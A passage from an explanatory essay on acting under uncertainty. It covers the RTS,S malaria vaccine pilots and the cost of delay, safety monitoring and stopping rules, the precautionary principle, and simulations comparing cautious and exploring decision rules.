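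The deaths among girls were harder to dismiss because, as Klein, Shann and colleagues (2016) stressed in *RTS,S Malaria Vaccine and Increased Mortality in Girls*, the trial had not shown that the vaccine saved lives overall. The trial was too small to measure an effect on deaths reliably. Among the older children, about three more per 1,000 died with the vaccine than without it. That difference could easily be chance, but it was also consistent with the vaccine doing more harm than good.

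### The pilots in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi

The European Medicines Agency gave the vaccine a favourable opinion in July 2015. According to *The Strategic Advisory Group of Experts (SAGE) on Immunization*, WHO's advisers also judged that its benefits outweighed its risks, but they recommended introducing it in stages to investigate the three signals and to find out whether families would bring their children back for all four doses. Scientific American's *First Proven Malaria Vaccine Rolled Out in Africa* reports that three international funders agreed to pay $52 million for the staged introduction.

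In 2019 the three countries began giving the vaccine in a randomly chosen subset of 158 areas, while the other areas waited. More than 26,000 local people reported children's deaths, and 18 hospitals looked for meningitis and severe malaria. *Feasibility, safety, and impact of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* (Asante, Mathanga and colleagues, 2024) describes the results after two years, by which time 652,673 children had received at least one dose.

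| Vaccine areas compared with the others | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions with meningitis | −37% | −78% to +79% |
| Hospital admissions with cerebral malaria | +3% | −39% to +74% |
| Hospital admissions with severe malaria | −32% | −51% to −5% |
| Deaths, excluding injuries | −9% | −18% to 0% |

The vaccine's effect on deaths was about the same for girls and boys. WHO recommended wider use in October 2021. After nearly four years, deaths had fallen by 13%, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Expert comment*.

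The pilot results rule out the tenfold increase in meningitis risk that the trial had suggested, but not a doubling. About three-quarters of the eligible children had a first dose, so a tenfold increase in risk among them would have raised admissions in those areas almost eightfold. In a later safety study, about four unvaccinated children per 100,000 had laboratory-confirmed meningitis each year, and about 725 per 100,000 died of all causes. Doubling the meningitis risk would therefore add about four confirmed cases per 100,000 children each year, while cutting deaths by 9% would save about 65 children. The benefit is far larger even if laboratories confirm only a fraction of cases.

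### What the wait may have cost

Gavi's *It Took 35 years to Get a Malaria Vaccine. Why?* cites a 2020 estimate that the vaccine could save 14,000 to 51,000 young children a year. Multiplying by the six years between WHO's two recommendations gives 84,000 to 306,000 deaths. That overstates the deaths caused by running pilots first, because nobody could have supplied every child in 2015, and the pilots protected hundreds of thousands of children. The Star's *Long road to ending malaria* (2024) puts the number who died waiting in the tens of thousands.

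Slow distribution has also caused delays unrelated to safety. After WHO had cleared two malaria vaccines for international purchase, the Center for Global Development, a think tank, estimated that reaching all the children who need a vaccine would take another decade under the plans then in place.

Most of the six years produced no safety information. Works in Progress' *Why we didn't get a malaria vaccine sooner* reports that raising money, hiring staff and setting up the pilots took four years, while collecting the data that answered WHO's questions took only two. Meanwhile, GSK put its manufacturing on hold. If funders had prepared for a pilot while the trial was still running, the same evidence could have arrived years earlier.

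Whether WHO should have waited at all depends partly on how likely it was that the signals of harm were real. Suppose, with invented figures, that full introduction would avert 30,000 deaths a year if the signals were due to chance and cause 30,000 a year if they were real, and that a two-year study would show which was true. With a 10% credence that they were real, introducing the vaccine everywhere during those two years would avert an expected 54,000 − 6,000 = 48,000 deaths. On these figures, waiting is better only if the credence in harm is above 50%.

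That calculation leaves out trust in vaccines. If millions of girls had received a vaccine that turned out to be killing some of them, parents might also have refused the measles vaccine. At a 10% credence, such a collapse in trust would have to cause 480,000 deaths to justify the wait. According to Gavi, most researchers now agree that the extra study was warranted, and one doctor who worked on the follow-up cited public attitudes to vaccines as the reason. But supplies were limited anyway, so WHO could have recommended rolling out the vaccine as fast as factories could make it, with a lottery to decide which districts got it first. That would have kept a comparison group without holding back any doses.

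### Routine monitoring and stopping rules

After a pilot ends, health workers can keep recording illnesses and deaths. This is best at detecting harms that soon follow the treatment. In the RTS,S trial, children were about three times as likely to have a convulsion with fever in the first three days after one of the early doses as in the following weeks. The researchers compared these periods within the same children, so they could detect the effect from a handful of cases.

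Meningitis had no such pattern in time, and rare harms without one are much harder to find. *Safety of RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* (Haine, Oneko and colleagues, 2025), a GSK-funded study, followed 44,912 children with home visits and hospital checks. It found one confirmed case of meningitis among vaccinated children and one among the unvaccinated. The confidence interval runs from a 94% lower risk to a risk 15 times as high, so the study is nearly uninformative on this outcome despite its size.

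Monitoring also achieves nothing unless somebody acts on the results. A stopping rule specifies, before a programme begins, which results will pause or end it. People who have put years into a programme can usually find a reason to dismiss a bad result, and a rule makes that harder. It also guards against stopping a programme because of a false alarm. If researchers test for harm five times as the data come in, each time accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 14%.

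The RTS,S evaluators decided in advance when to run their main safety analysis. They calculated that after 24 months they would have enough cases for a 90% chance of detecting each signal, if it was as strong as in the trial. Setting the time in advance prevented anyone from choosing a convenient moment to look, although it was not quite a stopping rule. An independent board then reviewed the results.

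The donor and the charity could agree on a simpler rule. The clinician's severe cases are expected to have a 10% risk of death, and the rule might require a review if too many of the first 50 of these patients die. The table shows how often different thresholds would trigger a review if the risk is 10%, as planned, and if it is really 20%, perhaps because the drugs have run out.

| Review if at least this many of 50 die | Chance of a review if the risk is 10% | If the risk is 20% |
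|---|---|---|
| 7 | 23% | 90% |
| 9 | 6% | 69% |
| 11 | 1% | 42% |

No threshold avoids both kinds of error, so the choice depends on how much harm each would do. Suspending the clinic for a month while someone checks the drugs would lead to about 0.4 deaths if nothing was wrong. Missing a real problem for the rest of the year could lead to 2.5 deaths, since half of the severe cases would have had good care elsewhere. The donor should therefore prefer the lower threshold, provided the review is quick. If the review would take a year, a false alarm would lead to five deaths, and the higher thresholds look better.

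### When stopping comes too late

A stopping rule is useful only if stopping improves the outcome. Suppose the clinician has a 90% chance of averting five deaths a year and a 10% chance of causing five a year, and the donor will learn which after the first year. If she commits to five years, the expected total is 5 × (4.5 − 0.5) = 20 deaths averted. If she can withdraw after the first year, it is 4 + (4 × 4.5) = 22. The option to withdraw therefore averts two more deaths in expectation. But if only less skilled clinicians accept a one-year contract, and success averts 4.5 deaths a year instead of five, the total falls to 19.75, slightly below the 20 expected from the five-year contract.

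Some harms appear after the decision can no longer be reversed. The liver disease that followed Egypt's injections could take longer to appear than the campaigns lasted. So a rule to stop at the first sign of the disease might not have prevented any injections, even if doctors could have told which cases the injections had caused.

RTS,S itself may have a milder delayed effect, because it could slow the build-up of natural immunity, as some researchers once feared bed nets would. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* describes one trial site in Burkina Faso where researchers followed children for up to seven years. Vaccinated children later had more uncomplicated malaria than the others, though not more severe malaria, and a two-year pilot would have ended too soon to find this.

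Because of the same effect, ending a programme does not always restore the earlier situation. Delayed malaria is probably a greater danger when protection ends abruptly, as when children stop taking preventive drugs, than when a vaccine wears off gradually. A donor who stops paying for such drugs may leave children more vulnerable than if they had never taken them.

Other harms continue to spread after their cause has stopped. If resistant parasites double every year and nobody notices them for five years, there will be 32 times as many, and withdrawing the drug will not remove them quickly. The first release of a gene drive may be impossible to undo. Most of the checking for harms of this kind has to happen before the action, in a laboratory or on an isolated site, because even a small field trial may be irreversible.

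### The precautionary principle

If monitoring cannot catch every harm, one response is to avoid actions whose consequences are poorly understood. The precautionary principle, which has been prominent in environmental policy, is based on this idea. Critics call it inconsistent or too averse to risk. Some defenders treat it as a way of keeping options open until more is known, a benefit that expected value calculations already include as the value of information.

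Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, defend the precautionary principle on the grounds that people cannot list every possible outcome. They accept that somebody who could would not need the principle. But people have good evidence that they cannot, because they have often discovered possibilities they had not considered and can see that others overlook things too. Suppose a regulator compares a familiar option with a poorly understood one and counts only the known risks. If most surprises are unpleasant, the comparison will be biased towards the poorly understood option, and a rule against such options corrects this bias.

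Their strong version of the rule excludes any option that could bring an unfavourable surprise when a safe option is available. They show that the rule improves decisions if and only if the choice the person would otherwise make has a negative expected value when it includes the possibilities she is unaware of. The result is correct but of limited help, because she cannot calculate that value and can only judge it from how similar choices have turned out.

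Grant and Quiggin's reasoning also supports boldness where surprises tend to be good. In pure research, people cannot predict what they will discover, so an analysis of known benefits will undervalue the research. Grant and Quiggin suggest a budget for projects that look slightly worse than the safe alternative, which is worthwhile if the average unexpected benefit exceeds the budget.

They also suggest when people can reasonably trust an ordinary calculation. Someone who has usually noticed new possibilities at least n steps before they mattered has some reason to think she is aware of everything relevant to a decision that will play out within n steps. This favours short commitments, since the donor is more likely to foresee what matters in a one-year post than in a twenty-year one. But a short action can still have consequences long afterwards, as happened with hepatitis C.

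The strong rule needs a safe option, and the donor doesn't have one. If she keeps her money, an expected five more people die each year, so three years of caution would lead to an expected 15 more deaths.

She can compare that loss with the harm she fears. Let p be her credence that the clinic has a hidden harm, and H the number of people it would kill in its first year. Waiting a year avoids an expected p × H deaths but loses the expected (1 − p) × 5 lives the clinic would have saved. If p is 10%, the harm would have to kill more than 45 people to justify waiting, even if a year of study were certain to reveal it. If p is 1%, it would have to kill more than 495. A clinic using familiar drugs is unlikely to kill that many people, but a new organism that can reproduce might. The principle is most persuasive when a harm could spread or could not be undone and little would be lost by waiting.

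### Agents that explore or hold back

People can also learn about unknown harms by acting, so waiting may prolong the ignorance that seemed to justify it. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026), an entry in the EA Forum's essay competition, tests this with computer simulations. Claude Fable 5, an AI model, wrote the essay and the code, and dan.pandori reproduced the results.

The first simulation has ten possible projects, about half of them harmful, and a safe option worth zero. Each simulated agent makes 500 choices and gets a noisy result after every project it tries. One agent uses a single prior probability distribution. Two others share a wide set of priors but follow different rules. The first of these takes the safe option unless a project looks better on every prior. The second picks at random among the options that the maximality rule permits.

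| Agent | Average total value over 300 runs |
|---|---|
| Single prior | 661 |
| Set of priors, picks any permitted option | 670 |
| Set of priors, holds back when unsure | 0 |

The cautious agent did not act in any of the 300 runs. Because it never acted, it collected no data, and its range of estimates stayed too wide for it to act. The random picker learned from its mistakes and soon narrowed its choices. The damage therefore came from treating inaction as the default, not from imprecise probabilities alone.

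The result depends on prompt feedback and on harms small enough to recover from. In a second simulation, the agents never learn the consequences of their choice, and acting on a best guess does no better than tossing a coin. The essay concedes that DiGiovanni's argument about total consequences holds in such cases.

The third model compares policies instead of single actions. An agent can stay in a familiar field worth 1 per step, or enter an unfamiliar one. With probability p the new field is worth 2 per step. Otherwise the agent suffers a single loss of 50 and returns to the familiar field for the remaining steps. If there are T steps in all, exploring is better when

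p > 51 ÷ (T + 51)

With ten steps, exploring is better only if p is above 84%. The threshold falls to 34% with 100 steps and 9% with 500. An agent who knows only that p is between 15% and 90% should explore if there are 500 steps, because exploring is better at every probability in that range. The maximality rule therefore settles which policy to choose, even though the agent cannot predict what it will find.

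This is a good argument for pilots whose harms are limited and soon visible. But it assumes that a single visit reveals everything important about the new field, whereas Egypt's health workers gave millions of injections without learning about hepatitis C.

DiGiovanni similarly objects in his reply that discovering some new considerations is much easier than discovering all those that determine whether an action is good or bad overall. He adds that he never recommended inaction, since in his view there is no impartial reason to favour that either. In response, dan.pandori says they disagree about the facts, namely how clueless people are about the distant future and how hard it is to become less so.

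DiGiovanni's other objection is that nobody knows T, the number of steps remaining. Exploring is better for every p between 15% and 90% only if at least 290 steps remain. If the agent thinks there could be as few as 100, exploring might gain a great deal or might lose 28, and the maximality rule permits either policy. For the clinician's effect on deaths in the district, a step might be a few months, and the donor can expect to learn something useful before her next gift. For effects on the whole of history, she does not know how many centuries it would take to learn something useful, or whether people will have that long.
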